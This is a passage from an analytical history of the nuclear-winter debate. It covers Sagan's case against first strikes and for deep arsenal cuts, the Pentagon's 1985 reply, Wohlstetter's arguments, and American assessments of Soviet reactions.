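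Soviet leaders may also have had other reasons to hold back. Michaels, in *Politically unthinkable?* (2024), examines the American debates about a Soviet first strike and the limits of technical criticism of such scenarios. He wants both the scenarios and the criticism to account for how hard it would be politically to use nuclear weapons at all. Sagan's argument is a technical criticism because he grants that a government might want to launch a disarming strike and argues that the strike would fail. If the political obstacles were already large, *G* was always smaller than the scenarios implied, and nuclear winter strengthened an already strong deterrent.

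### Staying below the threshold

An attacker could try to avoid nuclear winter by using fewer warheads. Sagan accepted that a country could destroy 10 or 20 cities, or 100 silos of a particularly threatening missile, and stay well below the threshold for nuclear winter. The attacker might then hope that the victim would not retaliate for fear of pushing the total over the threshold. Strategists went on to debate this dilemma.

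Sagan answered that a strike this small can't disarm a superpower, because there are too many essential targets. It would provoke the victim and leave much of its retaliatory force untouched. In the formula, *q* falls to about zero, but *G* also shrinks and *r* grows. If *G* drops from 10 to 2 and *r* rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the attacker can expect 2 − 10, or −8. The victim might retaliate at once against a few important cities, or wait months until most of the smoke had fallen and then retaliate on a large scale, which would prolong the climatic effects but make them less severe.

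Britain, France and China had far fewer targets, so a superpower might have destroyed all their fixed nuclear forces without causing a nuclear winter. Such an attack would have come closer to causing one than the number of targets suggested, because strategic sites in Europe lie so close to towns. Here Sagan relied on the older deterrent of retaliation, since Britain and France had missile submarines that would survive the attack.

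The threshold also mattered for extended deterrence. If a large nuclear attack ruins the country that launches it, a large American attack in response to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would be suicide even if the Soviet Union never fired back. Alan Weiner drew this conclusion and proposed that NATO threaten to use only small nuclear weapons, and only on the battlefield. He presumed that neither side would then risk approaching the threshold by using larger weapons, so the danger of rapid escalation "virtually disappears".

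Any plan to keep a nuclear war below the threshold for nuclear winter assumes that both armies would know how close they were to it, but Sagan could place the threshold only somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. He doubted that anyone could contain a small nuclear war, given the likelihood of broken communications, panic and decisions made in minutes. Some battlefield weapons were also larger than strategic ones. The Pershing I, officially a tactical missile, could carry a warhead of up to 400 kilotons, while the strategic Poseidon carried 40-kiloton warheads. Sagan thought tactical warheads could easily burn cities by accident in a region as densely settled as Europe.

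### Warheads that dig, and other technical escapes

Better weapons posed a more serious difficulty for Sagan's argument. By 1983 the Pershing II missile could reportedly land a warhead within about 40 metres of its target, and engineers were working on warheads that bury themselves before exploding. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres underground digs a crater about 60 metres across. Sagan reckoned that accurate burrowing warheads of one to ten kilotons could reliably destroy even very hard silos and underground command posts. They would start few fires and raise little dust into the stratosphere, so several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter.

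Sagan's main objection to warheads designed to avoid a nuclear winter was that they would be "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon". A rival would see their deployment as preparation for a disarming attack that was safe for the climate, and might respond by building up its missile defences. The victim's submarines could still retaliate. Replacing the arsenals would take years, during which there would be enough new warheads to alarm the other side and enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter. The superpowers could avoid this by first cutting their older warheads below the threshold for a nuclear winter, but Sagan observed that this would amount to the major disarmament he was already proposing.

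These are good reasons not to build the weapons, but they don't apply to an attacker that already has a full set of accurate burrowing warheads. For that attacker, *q* would be close to zero, and only the fear of retaliation would deter it. A first strike was suicidal because of the weapons that the superpowers happened to own in 1983, and engineers could design different ones.

A leading American strategist had publicly suggested a treaty to ban warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons and to forbid attacks on cities. Sagan answered that the limit on yield would protect the ozone layer but not affect the cooling of a nuclear winter. He said nobody could verify the promise to spare cities, because even if inspectors arrived unannounced at a silo and read the target coordinates, the crew could change them an hour later. He saw only some symbolic value in such a promise.

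In March 1983, President Reagan proposed a system to intercept Soviet missiles. Sagan cited optimistic estimates that 5 to 30 per cent of attacking warheads would get through such a defence. In a nearly full exchange of the 18,000 strategic warheads in the two arsenals, that would be 900 to 5,400 warheads, enough to cause a nuclear winter. Most competent estimates, he wrote, put the share at 50 to 99 per cent, and an opponent could build more warheads to offset expected losses. Interceptors that worked close to the ground could even start fires, because the attacker might set its warheads to explode when hit. A shield can reduce the damage that a country launching a first strike suffers from retaliation, but it can't prevent the smoke caused by that country's own warheads.

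Shelters, too, would reduce the harm but not remove it. Most designs provided food and water for a week or two, while the cold might last for many months. Few families could afford a shelter good enough for such a long stay, and people who came out after six or nine months would find agriculture destroyed, insects multiplying, and strong ultraviolet light. Even perfect shelters for every American and Soviet citizen would do nothing for countries such as India, Brazil or Nigeria, which Sagan thought could collapse without any bombs falling on them.

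Sagan also considered whether a country that feared attack might strengthen the deterrent by moving its silos and mobile launchers into cities and forests, so that even a barely adequate first strike would almost certainly cause a nuclear winter. This would raise *q* nearly to 1 and answer most doubts about whether silo strikes make enough smoke. It would also make the country's own cities targets. Sagan thought such a move would make nuclear war so much more likely, or more dangerous, that the country would probably decide against it. If it went ahead, satellites would reveal the move and other countries would object.

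One could accept the science and still reject Sagan's policy. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), found that hawks used nuclear winter to argue for limited nuclear options, modern weapons that did less environmental damage, and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for mutual assured destruction, arms control or disarmament. The article in Reason sided with the hawks, recommending new weapons, fallout shelters, missile defence and the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and starts fewer fires. It opposed a freeze because that would preserve the older Soviet weapons that posed the greatest climatic risk.

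Both camps wanted less smoke, which could be achieved by reducing the number of warheads or by changing their design and targets. It follows from Sagan's remarks on treaties that reducing the number would be easier to verify. Satellites can confirm large cuts in missiles, at least in the early stages, but they can't see where a missile is aimed.

### Cuts of more than 90 per cent

Sagan therefore proposed to bring the world's strategic arsenals below the threshold, which he said would take a cut of more than 90 per cent. The former diplomat George Kennan had already called for halving the arsenals and eventually cutting them by more than 84 per cent. A cut of 84 per cent would have left about 2,900 of the superpowers' 18,000 strategic warheads, still above the threshold. A cut of 90 per cent would leave 1,800, just inside the upper end of Sagan's range for the threshold. He also wrote that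 a prudent government should assume a threshold below the lower end. That would leave fewer than 500 warheads worldwide, a cut of about 97 per cent.

Sagan thought a country could still deter its enemies with an arsenal below the threshold for nuclear winter. About a thousand warheads, or a few hundred megatons, was comparable to the arsenals that governments had declared an unmistakable deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s, and modern weapons were accurate enough that fewer would do. He suggested that only an arsenal this small might now be credible, since a government that threatens to use more is threatening to ruin its own country.

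Sagan's case for cutting nuclear arsenals didn't depend on anybody planning a first strike. A computer fault, an unauthorized launch or a leader's madness, alone or together, could cause a climatic catastrophe only if arsenals were above the threshold for nuclear winter. The case therefore also applied to wars that began without an attacker weighing the consequences.

Sagan compared the arms-reduction proposals of the time by how soon each would reach the threshold. One popular version of the nuclear freeze called for cuts of 5 to 10 per cent a year after the freeze. An arsenal takes about 22 years to shrink by nine-tenths at 10 per cent a year, and about 45 years at 5 per cent. Under the "build-down" favoured by Al Gore, then a congressman, each side could modernize its missiles if it retired more warheads than it added. Sagan estimated that this would not bring the total below the threshold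 until around 2020, which he thought too slow. He preferred the "deep cuts" of Kennan and the retired admiral Noel Gayler, under which both countries would hand over the fission triggers of their warheads for use as fuel in power plants. This plan might have reached the threshold by 2000.

Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals weaken the argument that a first strike would be suicide. As each side gives up silos, its rival needs fewer warheads to destroy the rest, until a complete disarming strike would be too small to cause a nuclear winter that harmed the attacker. A country that disarms alone also reduces the number of warheads its rival would need. Sagan expected this problem to make governments reluctant to begin cuts. He wanted each side to keep a retaliatory force that could survive any attack, and suggested that the superpowers help each other build one. He also wanted missiles to carry a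 single warhead, so that an attacker could no longer destroy several missiles with one of its own. Britain, France and China would have to join later, since their arsenals would matter more as those of the superpowers shrank.

With few warheads left, the superpowers would again depend on the threat of retaliation alone to prevent an attack, and the doubts about whether anyone would carry it out would return. But if deterrence failed, the war would be much less likely to starve the rest of the world.

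## The Pentagon's reply of 1985 and the dispute over retaliation

Sagan aimed his argument at the country that fires first, but it also applies to the country that retaliates. Smoke from a retaliatory strike would add to the smoke from the attack, and winds would carry it back to the country that retaliated. Commanders already had reasons not to retaliate, and after 1983 they also had to consider that doing so could starve their own survivors, even if the enemy had no weapons left.

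The harm done by the extra smoke depends on how much is already in the air. Suppose, purely for illustration, that retaliation adds smoke with an optical depth of 1. The formula given earlier, e^(−τ), then yields these shares of sunlight:

| Optical depth after the attack | Sunlight before retaliation | Sunlight after retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% |

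After a light attack, the victim's own retaliation would cause most of the darkness. After an all-out attack on cities, the sky would already be so dark that more smoke would mainly make the darkness last longer. The climatic case for not retaliating is therefore strongest after a small attack, when the victim also has the most people and farmland left to lose.

The traditional form of retaliation, in which surviving submarines burn the attacker's cities, also makes the most smoke per warhead. In the RAND paper *Nuclear winter: implications for U.S. and Soviet nuclear strategy*, Romero (1984) expected that planners would at once stop assigning their reserve forces to attack cities directly.

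Retaliation would also harm countries outside the war. John Ahearne, vice president of the research institute Resources for the Future, discussed this harm at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in March 1985, and the institute's magazine, Resources, published part of his talk. According to one study he cited, India would be freezing fifteen days after a nuclear war in July. Another speaker pointed out that a single day of freezing temperatures could destroy Japan's entire rice crop. An American president who retaliated against the Soviet Union might therefore ruin Japan, a country he had promised to protect.

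### What the attacker gains from the victim's fear

An attacker who understands this will think retaliation less likely. In the calculation set out earlier, the attacker expects to lose *rR* through retaliation and *qS* through the nuclear winter that its own weapons cause. The finding raises *q*, the probability of that winter, but lowers *r*, the probability that the victim fires back.

With the same invented values as before (*R* = 100 and *S* = 50), if the finding reduces *r* from 30 to 10 per cent, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation falls from 30 to 10. The nuclear winter caused by the attack itself makes up the difference only if *q* is at least 40 per cent. For a strike with thousands of warheads, *q* might well be that high. For a strike on a few airfields, *q* is almost zero, so the finding can only make that strike more attractive, unless the victim has a smaller reply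 that the attacker expects it to use.

The effect is worst for threats made on behalf of an ally. RAND's *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (1985) called the prospect of nuclear winter another reason for NATO countries to doubt the American commitment to defend them. It also concluded that the distinction between "tactical" or "theater" weapons and strategic ones would disappear, since smoke from a battlefield weapon would spread beyond the battlefield. Nuclear winter also gave West Germans, who had long worried that the United States would not use nuclear weapons to save them, more reason to fear that it would use them.

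### Weinberger's report to Congress

In the Defense Authorization Act for 1985, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to review the science of nuclear winter by 1 March, evaluate its implications for strategy, targeting, procurement, arms control and civil defence, and explain how the department would act on them. Weinberger (1985) answered with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*.

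He conceded that there was "fairly general agreement" that smoke and dust from a major nuclear attack could cool at least the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. He accepted that even the milder climatic effects might be as destructive to the survivors as the other horrors of nuclear war, and that the most severe effects predicted would probably be worse. He also quoted the National Academy of Sciences, whose December 1984 report found a "clear possibility" that a nuclear war would severely affect large parts of the northern temperate lands.

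But Weinberger held that nobody could yet predict the size of these effects, "even in gross terms". Much of his criticism of the 1983 study concerned its smoke estimates, which used average values for the area burned, the fuel and the smoke it released. His department had paid for a study of wildfire smoke by Small and Bush, two researchers at the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation. They analyzed 3,500 hypothetical targets in wild land, giving each its own monthly weather and vegetation, and found less smoke than the 1983 study had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This correction applies only to wildfires, so it does not change the smoke estimate for the attack on 100 cities, in which all the smoke came from burning towns.

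Weinberger put the uncertainty about the most important fine dust at roughly a factor of ten. He repeated the limits that Sagan's group had admitted in its one-column model, and added that the model cooled the land too quickly because it spread the smoke over the whole hemisphere from the start. He also reported fairly the first results from three-dimensional models, not all of which pointed towards a milder outcome. Rain might remove much of the smoke as it spread, but sunlight would heat the rest and lift it higher, where it would last longer.

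A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, wrote that the possibility of no long-term climatic effect was "no more excluded" than months of freezing temperatures. Weinberger quoted this with approval, but it also meant that the Pentagon's own advisers could not rule out the catastrophe. Military planners do not usually ignore a danger because they can't measure it. They bought forces to meet a Soviet first strike, for example, though nobody could calculate its probability.

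Research spending was modest for a danger of that size. The Pentagon spent $400,000 in 1983 and $1.1 million in 1984, and planned $2.5 million for 1986, while the Department of Energy spent about $2 million a year. The record of a 14 March hearing at the US House of Representatives (1985) includes concern that the military's request was so small.

### Why the Pentagon kept its policy

Weinberger concluded that the finding "only strengthen[s]" the need to prevent nuclear war, and that the government was already preventing it in the right way. He relied on deterrence, arms reductions and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme.

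1. The Soviet leadership valued its military forces and its tools of political control above all, so the United States had to be able to destroy them.
2. Threatening civilians was "neither a prudent nor a moral means" of deterrence, and American strategy did not target population. Studies that assumed attacks on cities therefore gave a distorted picture.
3. More accurate weapons needed less explosive power. Over about 20 years, the United States had cut the number of its warheads by some 30 per cent and their total yield by nearly a factor of four. Replacing old missiles such as the Titan would reduce the climatic danger further.
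4. If war came anyway, a president with many limited options and command systems that survived an attack could persuade the enemy to stop before the smoke became dangerous.

The second point matters most for the climate and is the weakest. Warheads aimed at military targets inside Moscow would have burned the city, even if planners did not mean to hit the city itself. Rueter and Kalil noted in 1991 that the Pentagon still wanted large warheads such as those of the MX missile, and that its plans still called for attacks on cities.

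Weinberger's fourth point directly addresses the retaliator's dilemma, since a small reply adds little smoke. But he wrote that earlier policy had already produced "a wide range" of targeting options. For him, the nuclear winter finding was a reason to keep these options and perhaps adjust them, which is a much weaker claim than saying the country needed new weapons.

He rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter could replace any part of the deterrent, because the United States could not be confident that Soviet leaders would expect one from every attack it might need to deter. This objection is sound. It fits the calculation above, in which the climate does nothing to deter a small strike, and it raises the problem of a danger that only one side believes in.

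Weinberger pointed to the administration's proposal to limit each superpower to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, a cut of about a third. Together the two countries would have kept 10,000, five times the upper end of Sagan's range for the climatic threshold. Weinberger admitted that near-term cuts would probably do little to reduce the consequences of a war that used most of the remaining weapons. He argued that even a single layer of missile interceptors might protect the atmosphere better than any reduction the Soviet Union was likely to accept.

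This claim depends on how many warheads a shield would stop, and Weinberger gave no figure. A few months after he sent Congress his conclusions, his own department received a more cautious study. The Palomar Corporation, a consulting firm, had begun studying the policy question for the Defense Nuclear Agency in May 1984 and delivered *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis* in the summer of 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the study argued that defences might lower the risk of a nuclear winter but might raise it if the attacked country retaliated massively, and that smoke could blind the defences' sensors. It also warned that moving people from cities to the countryside, as civil defence plans required, would not necessarily help them survive in the long run.

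He treated uncertainty differently depending on the policy. Civil defence planners would change nothing until the science improved, and the department lacked the knowledge to judge new measures against climatic effects. Lower explosions might start fewer fires but spread more fallout. Yet he held that the mere possibility of a nuclear winter "adds urgency" to the modernization programme. If the science was too weak to justify changing plans, it could not justify speeding up that programme either.

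Sagan made a similar complaint at the hearing on 14 March, the Los Angeles Times reported. He said that the Pentagon had used the survey to defend its policies instead of reappraising them, and that it had left out the effects on food production, plants and animals, and society. He would have given it a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a graduate paper. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary who defended the survey, said that he had heard no science from Sagan and would not give Sagan's testimony even an F. Perle maintained that an effective deterrent force was the best assurance against a nuclear winter. Sagan could have agreed with that, but the two disagreed about how large the force had to be.

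### Wohlstetter's case for smaller weapons

Albert Wohlstetter had advised American governments on nuclear strategy for 35 years and had done much to develop the idea of a protected second-strike force. He made the most careful case for the hawkish reading in "Between an Unfree World and None", published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1985. The argument grew out of an older quarrel, in which he had called the threat to annihilate Soviet society a bluff because carrying it out would also end society in the West and possibly life on Earth. He wrote this in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, answering the historian Theodore Draper.

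Wohlstetter's main premise was that a deterrent depends on how likely the punishment is as well as how terrible it is. Soviet generals whose invasion of Western Europe had stalled would be more tempted to try a few nuclear strikes to avoid defeat if they expected the American president to choose surrender over suicide. Wohlstetter added that some supporters of mutual assured destruction wanted to make a suicidal threat look real by launching missiles automatically on electronic warning of an attack, which would be a step toward Kahn's doomsday machine.

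Nuclear winter strengthened this premise, since it made an all-out reply suicidal even if the Soviets did not answer it. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic*, a column on the Foreign Affairs article, reports that Wohlstetter did not deny that enough warheads on enough flammable targets could freeze the world. He doubted that anyone would fight such a war. The National Academy of Sciences had assumed some 25,000 warheads, 3,500 of them over 1,000 cities. A Swedish study assumed that bombs would fall on Jakarta, Bombay and New Delhi, where neither superpower had forces. Wohlstetter expected a war to begin with selective strikes on airfields or troops, and he thought the Soviets could plan those strikes with small, accurate warheads that raised little smoke.

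So he wanted the West to have such weapons too, especially non-nuclear ones. He wrote in his letter that, with the poor accuracy planners expected in the late 1950s, destroying a military target might have killed people across 1,000 square miles. He added that a 1980s cruise missile with a small nuclear warhead could reduce that area to one square mile, and a non-nuclear warhead with better guidance could reduce it to a thousandth of a square mile.

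These figures allow a rough check of the climatic claim. A thousand such nuclear strikes would cover 1,000 square miles, or about 2,600 square kilometres. Even if every one hit a dense city centre with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 3.3 per cent of it became smoke, as Sagan's group assumed for the attack on 100 cities, the strikes would produce about 9 million tonnes of smoke. That is under a tenth of Sagan's threshold, provided that the fires did not spread far beyond the blast area.

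Smaller warheads alone would not prevent a nuclear winter. The physicist Freeman Dyson feared that the theory would start a race to make war "safe" again, with both sides building only warheads under 100 kilotons. The column's writer found it strange that anyone would regret less destructive weapons. But the 1983 study had modeled a winter caused by 100-kiloton warheads falling on 100 cities. Slightly smaller warheads would have nearly the same effect on the same targets, so a planner who reduced the yield without changing the targets would gain a false sense of safety.

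Draper doubted that anyone could keep such a war small. He reminded Wohlstetter that Brodie, in 1963, had called violence between great opponents "inherently difficult to control", because in modern times its level had always tended to rise. Wohlstetter disagreed, because the losing side would have the strongest possible reason not to escalate if escalating meant suicide. Nuclear winter strengthens that incentive, but it doesn't help a government that has lost contact with its forces or doesn't know how close the smoke is to the threshold. Draper had the stronger argument on those questions, since neither man could point to a limited nuclear war between great powers that had stayed limited.

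Rueter and Kalil cite Altfeld and Cimbala's *Targeting for Nuclear Winter* (1985), an essay in the US Army War College's journal, alongside Weinberger and Wohlstetter as examples of those who sought the answer in different weapons and targets. They also cite Colin Gray, who had argued in 1980 that the United States should plan to win a nuclear war. By 1990 Gray accepted that the superpowers could not regard their arsenals as "instruments of military decision", though he still thought that governments had to fit nuclear weapons into their military strategy and that better command systems were worth buying.

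### The case for a modest arsenal

Gray's article on nuclear winter appeared in the summer 1985 issue of The Washington Quarterly, which also carried an essay by Horowitz and Lieber on the future of deterrence. Rueter and Kalil cite that essay for the opposite reading, along with Admiral Noel Gayler's July 1984 testimony to Congress and "Mutual Deterrence or Nuclear Suicide", a piece in Science by the economist Herbert Simon.

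1. A country that launches thousands of warheads ruins itself, whoever wins.
2. It follows that no government can use a large arsenal to win a war, and plans for fighting one have no purpose.
3. What remains is to deter small attacks and reckless leaders. The certain loss of ten or twenty cities outweighs anything that an attacker could hope to gain.
4. A few hundred warheads on submarines can threaten that loss after any first strike.
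5. Such a force can carry out its threat without ruining its owner's climate, so its threat is easier to believe than that of a large arsenal.

The fifth step, which Sagan had also suggested, uses the retaliator's dilemma to argue for cuts. A government with 300 warheads would be less deterred from retaliating by the smoke its own attack would cause than one whose only plan calls for 5,000. Hawks had shown that a threat of all-out retaliation wasn't credible, but this objection doesn't apply to a small arsenal, which can't carry out an attack on that scale.

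The case also has weak points. Step 2 goes too far, since the finding makes only very large or very smoky wars suicidal. A planner with accurate weapons and remote targets could still hope to fight a smaller war, as Wohlstetter feared the Soviets would. Step 3 threatens cities, which Wohlstetter and the Catholic bishops thought immoral however few cities were threatened. It also leaves a president facing a strike on one airfield with an awkward choice, unless some of the few hundred warheads are accurate enough for an equally small reply. A modest force can include such weapons, so the two camps' best ideas are compatible.

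### How much of this followed from the science

Rueter and Kalil thought that hawks and doves had both responded ideologically, and that this showed the "theological nature" of the debate on nuclear strategy. They found more flexibility in a third group, the "pragmatic Center". Ahearne had predicted in 1985 that people's conclusions would depend on the positions they had held before hearing of nuclear winter. People who already thought that nuclear war would destroy several countries saw no reason to change policy, while those who expected a global cataclysm took nuclear winter as proof of their view.

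Weinberger practically confirmed this about his own side when he observed that the administration's policies tended to reduce climatic effects "even though they were instituted before such effects were under investigation". Romero had reached a similar conclusion about weapons design, writing that the finding might accelerate existing trends without creating new ones. On the other side, Gayler and Kennan had wanted deep cuts for reasons unrelated to smoke.

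An old recommendation can still be good, though, and the better test is whether the finding gives a new reason to accept it. The finding does give a new reason to take cities off target lists, including the lists for retaliation, because burning cities would fill the air with smoke. It also supports having some small reply available, since the victim's fear of the smoke from its own retaliation weakens deterrence most when the attack is small. And it counts against keeping thousands of warheads for a single massive exchange, which would ruin the side that ordered it.

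The nuclear winter finding offers much less support for the MX or for missile defence, because the case for each depended on other matters, such as the vulnerability of American silos and the share of warheads that interceptors could stop. It also does not show that a country can safely cut its forces alone, and the threshold for a nuclear winter was too uncertain to establish how many warheads are few enough.

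Governments mostly drew no conclusions from nuclear winter. Rueter and Kalil list several notable books on strategy from 1989 and 1990 that do not address it, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon. In *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) judge that the consequences of using nuclear weapons have remained "only incidental" to nuclear policy in the forty years since the first findings.

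## Soviet reactions and the disadvantage of being the side that fears nuclear winter

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023) suggest why American planners have deliberately left nuclear winter out of their strategy. They wrote *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the American military. In their view, planners have partly felt helpless, since any major nuclear power could cause a nuclear winter and no country can rule one out alone. They also give a "largely unspoken" reason, which is that a country does worse in deterrence, in crises and in war if its rivals believe it fears nuclear winter more than they do.

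The physics of nuclear winter matters directly only after an attack. Before then, deterrence depends on what leaders believe about it. Weinberger came close to making this point in 1985, when he doubted that Soviet leaders would expect a nuclear winter from every attack. Scouras and colleagues base their whole comparison on such beliefs, including what each side thinks the other believes.

### Who is afraid, and who knows it

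At present, they believe, neither side takes nuclear winter into account, so deterrence rests on the older fears of blast, fire and fallout. In a crisis, either government may resort to brinkmanship, raising the danger for both until the other gives way, and neither has fear of the climatic effects as a further reason to stop. Small nuclear wars are no less likely than before. War in general is somewhat more likely, perhaps only slightly, than it would be if leaders feared those effects. The main harm would come if a war began, since both sides would fight it with plans that ignore the smoke. In the worst case, billions more people would die in the following months and years, many of them in countries outside the war.

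If both sides fear nuclear winter, and each knows that the other does, an all-out war becomes less likely. Brinkmanship also becomes less attractive, especially once a crisis has turned violent. Both governments would want to stop a nuclear war between smaller powers such as India and Pakistan, because the smoke could harm their own countries too. But mutual fear may make a small nuclear war between the two sides more likely, because leaders who trust that neither side would dare to escalate have less reason to hold back from the first small strike.

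If only one side fears nuclear winter, its threats of retaliation are less credible because its rival expects it to hesitate. The rival can take greater risks in a crisis, and in a limited war the frightened side is less willing to keep fighting or escalate. The unafraid side can also try to increase its rival's fear. Scouras and colleagues conclude that each side gains if "the other side, but not itself" worries about nuclear winter.

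They give no numbers, but the attacker's calculation used earlier, *G* − *rR* − *qS*, can illustrate the logic. Suppose again that the attacker gains 10 (*G*) from an attack, loses 100 (*R*) if the victim retaliates and loses 50 (*S*) if a nuclear winter follows. The probability of retaliation (*r*) is 10 per cent if the victim fears nuclear winter and 30 per cent if it doesn't. An attacker that fears nuclear winter puts its probability (*q*) at 50 per cent after a large attack and zero after a small one, while an attacker that doesn't fear it puts the probability at zero after either. For simplicity, the gain and the retaliation are the same for both sizes of attack.

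| Who fears nuclear winter | Attacker's expected result, large attack | Attacker's expected result, small attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | −20 | −20 |
| Both sides | −25 | 0 |
| Only the victim | 0 | 0 |
| Only the attacker | −45 | −20 |

A country that might be attacked is safer if it doesn't fear nuclear winter, or at least doesn't seem to, whatever its rival believes. If the rival is afraid, the country's own fear raises the value of a large attack to the rival from −45 to −25. If the rival isn't afraid, that fear raises the value from −20 to 0. The same is true for the rival, so both have an incentive to appear unafraid. Yet both would be a little safer from a large attack if both were afraid than if neither were. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

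For a small attack, mutual fear is worse than mutual indifference, because it makes the victim hesitate without frightening the attacker. (An attacker who feared nuclear winter would also expect more damage from a very large reply, which the table leaves out.)

These results depend on how much fear weakens the will to retaliate, and nobody can measure that. Scouras and colleagues call the size of the disadvantage highly uncertain. It is probably small for a direct attack on a superpower's cities, where even a slight chance of retaliation is enough to deter one. It matters most for threats that were already hard to believe, such as the American promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, or the threats of annihilation that Wohlstetter had called a bluff.

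Some officials would reject the whole comparison because they think nuclear war is already so terrible that nuclear winter makes no difference to deterrence. Scouras and colleagues call this illogical, since it matters greatly whether hundreds of millions of people die or billions. They admit, though, that if planners believe this, the belief becomes true, because a danger can't deter leaders who ignore it.

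### What Soviet officials said about nuclear winter

The Soviet Union is the obvious test of the claim that fearing nuclear winter puts a side at a disadvantage, because its officials said at once that the finding was correct. In late 1983 the news agency TASS used it to condemn the "inhuman aspirations of the US imperialists". Soviet spokesmen also said that their own scientists had confirmed the finding independently.

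American officials wanted to know whether Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter. The CIA, working with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy, prepared a secret assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), which drew on scientists, diplomats, foreign media and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. Leon Goure, an analyst at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, studied the same question for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. His *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) covered 1983 and early 1984, and *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986) extended the account to the middle of 1986.

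The main Soviet calculation came from Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Computing Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and his colleague G. L. Stenchikov. They finished a report in August 1983, about four months after the review meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their model was the first to simulate a nuclear winter in three dimensions, but it was an old American model, and they ran it with American estimates of smoke and dust. Simulating one year took 40 hours on their Soviet computer. Aleksandrov said that an American Cray-1 would need about eight minutes.

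The Soviet modellers also made a serious mistake by treating dust as though it absorbed sunlight as strongly as soot, which overstated the absorption by a factor of three. MacCracken estimated that this was equivalent to putting about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke into the air, while Turco's team had assumed 225 million. The CIA estimated roughly 700 million. In the Soviet model, the United States cooled by about 40 °C, compared with around 10 °C in Western models that accounted for the oceans.

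Soviet scientists admitted the error privately, but Soviet officials kept using the result. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, reduced the optical depth of the smoke from 7 to 2.2. By the formula e^(−τ), the share of a vertical beam of sunlight that gets through rises from 0.1 per cent to about 11 per cent. They published the milder results in English, but Goure found that other Soviet writers ignored them and kept citing the 1983 study. When American scientists published milder estimates in 1986, the newspapers *Pravda* and *Red Star* suggested that the Pentagon had ordered them.

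The Soviet research could not independently confirm the 1983 study because it reused that study's assumptions, though the CIA noted that a few Western scientists considered it original. Goure found signs that some of the Soviet scientists were genuinely worried. The same propaganda could come from sincere researchers and from officials who cared only about its effect on the West.

### Whether Soviet forces or plans changed

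The intelligence analysts wrote that the private beliefs of Soviet leaders were "not known". They guessed that the leaders expected cold and darkness in some regions but not the end of life on Earth. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences who promoted the research, said he had personally described the finding to foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov and Nikolai Ogarkov, who had been chief of the general staff.

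Nuclear winter by itself seemed unlikely to change Soviet weapons or policy. The evidence was not yet convincing, and Soviet leaders saw no American response to the danger that might have prompted one of their own. The Soviet Union was therefore likely to keep its heavy missiles and their many warheads.

Nuclear winter was especially awkward for the Soviet Union because its military doctrine favoured massive strikes before the enemy could fire. If the theory was right, such strikes would be suicidal, and Soviet planners seemed to doubt that anyone could keep a nuclear war small. The CIA expected them to avoid the contradiction by demanding a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. The Pentagon soon responded in much the same way to awkward evidence of its own.

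The Soviet Union may have had more to fear than the United States. Winds would carry smoke from America and Europe over Soviet territory sooner than they would carry Soviet smoke over America. Soviet farming was also more concentrated and less varied, so a cold summer might harm it more. If fear depended only on physical danger, Moscow should have reacted first.

Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of basic survival, the period in which fallout would be the main danger. Officials who expected a nuclear winter would have to plan for about a year, so the analysts thought a large increase in food stockpiles might show that the idea had influenced people at high levels. Nobody reported such an increase. According to Goure, Soviet writing on civil defence and military matters ignored nuclear winter, and he found no sign in open sources that it had affected targeting or strategy.

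That evidence has limits. Goure used only published material, and he noted that the Soviet military might have been doing secret research. He had heard one unconfirmed report of a request to analyse the climatic effects of using a few nuclear weapons in a single region. He and the CIA also worked for a government that would have welcomed evidence that Soviet concern was propaganda, which may have affected how they judged Soviet motives. It is less likely to have affected their conclusion that the missiles and military manuals had not changed, because that conclusion rested on things they could observe.

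Scouras and colleagues go further and doubt that the Soviet government believed its own statements, partly because it accepted such uncertain research so readily. This is a weak argument, since a government may quickly accept a theory that fits what it has long said about the horrors of nuclear war. The lack of change in Soviet forces is better evidence of disbelief, although the Pentagon's example shows that officials can accept a danger without changing their plans.

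### Fear for export

Moscow wanted Western governments and voters to fear nuclear winter. If the West accepted that even a small nuclear war would ruin the climate, NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first in Europe would be harder to believe. Soviet scientists accordingly said that 100 to 150 megatons would be enough to cause a nuclear winter, and Aleksandrov told foreign readers that a nuclear war of any size would destroy humanity or leave it worse off than in prehistoric times. Soviet spokesmen also cited nuclear winter in arguing against American missile defences and the missiles NATO planned to deploy in Western Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20. In the autumn of 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners mentioned nuclear winter about once a week.

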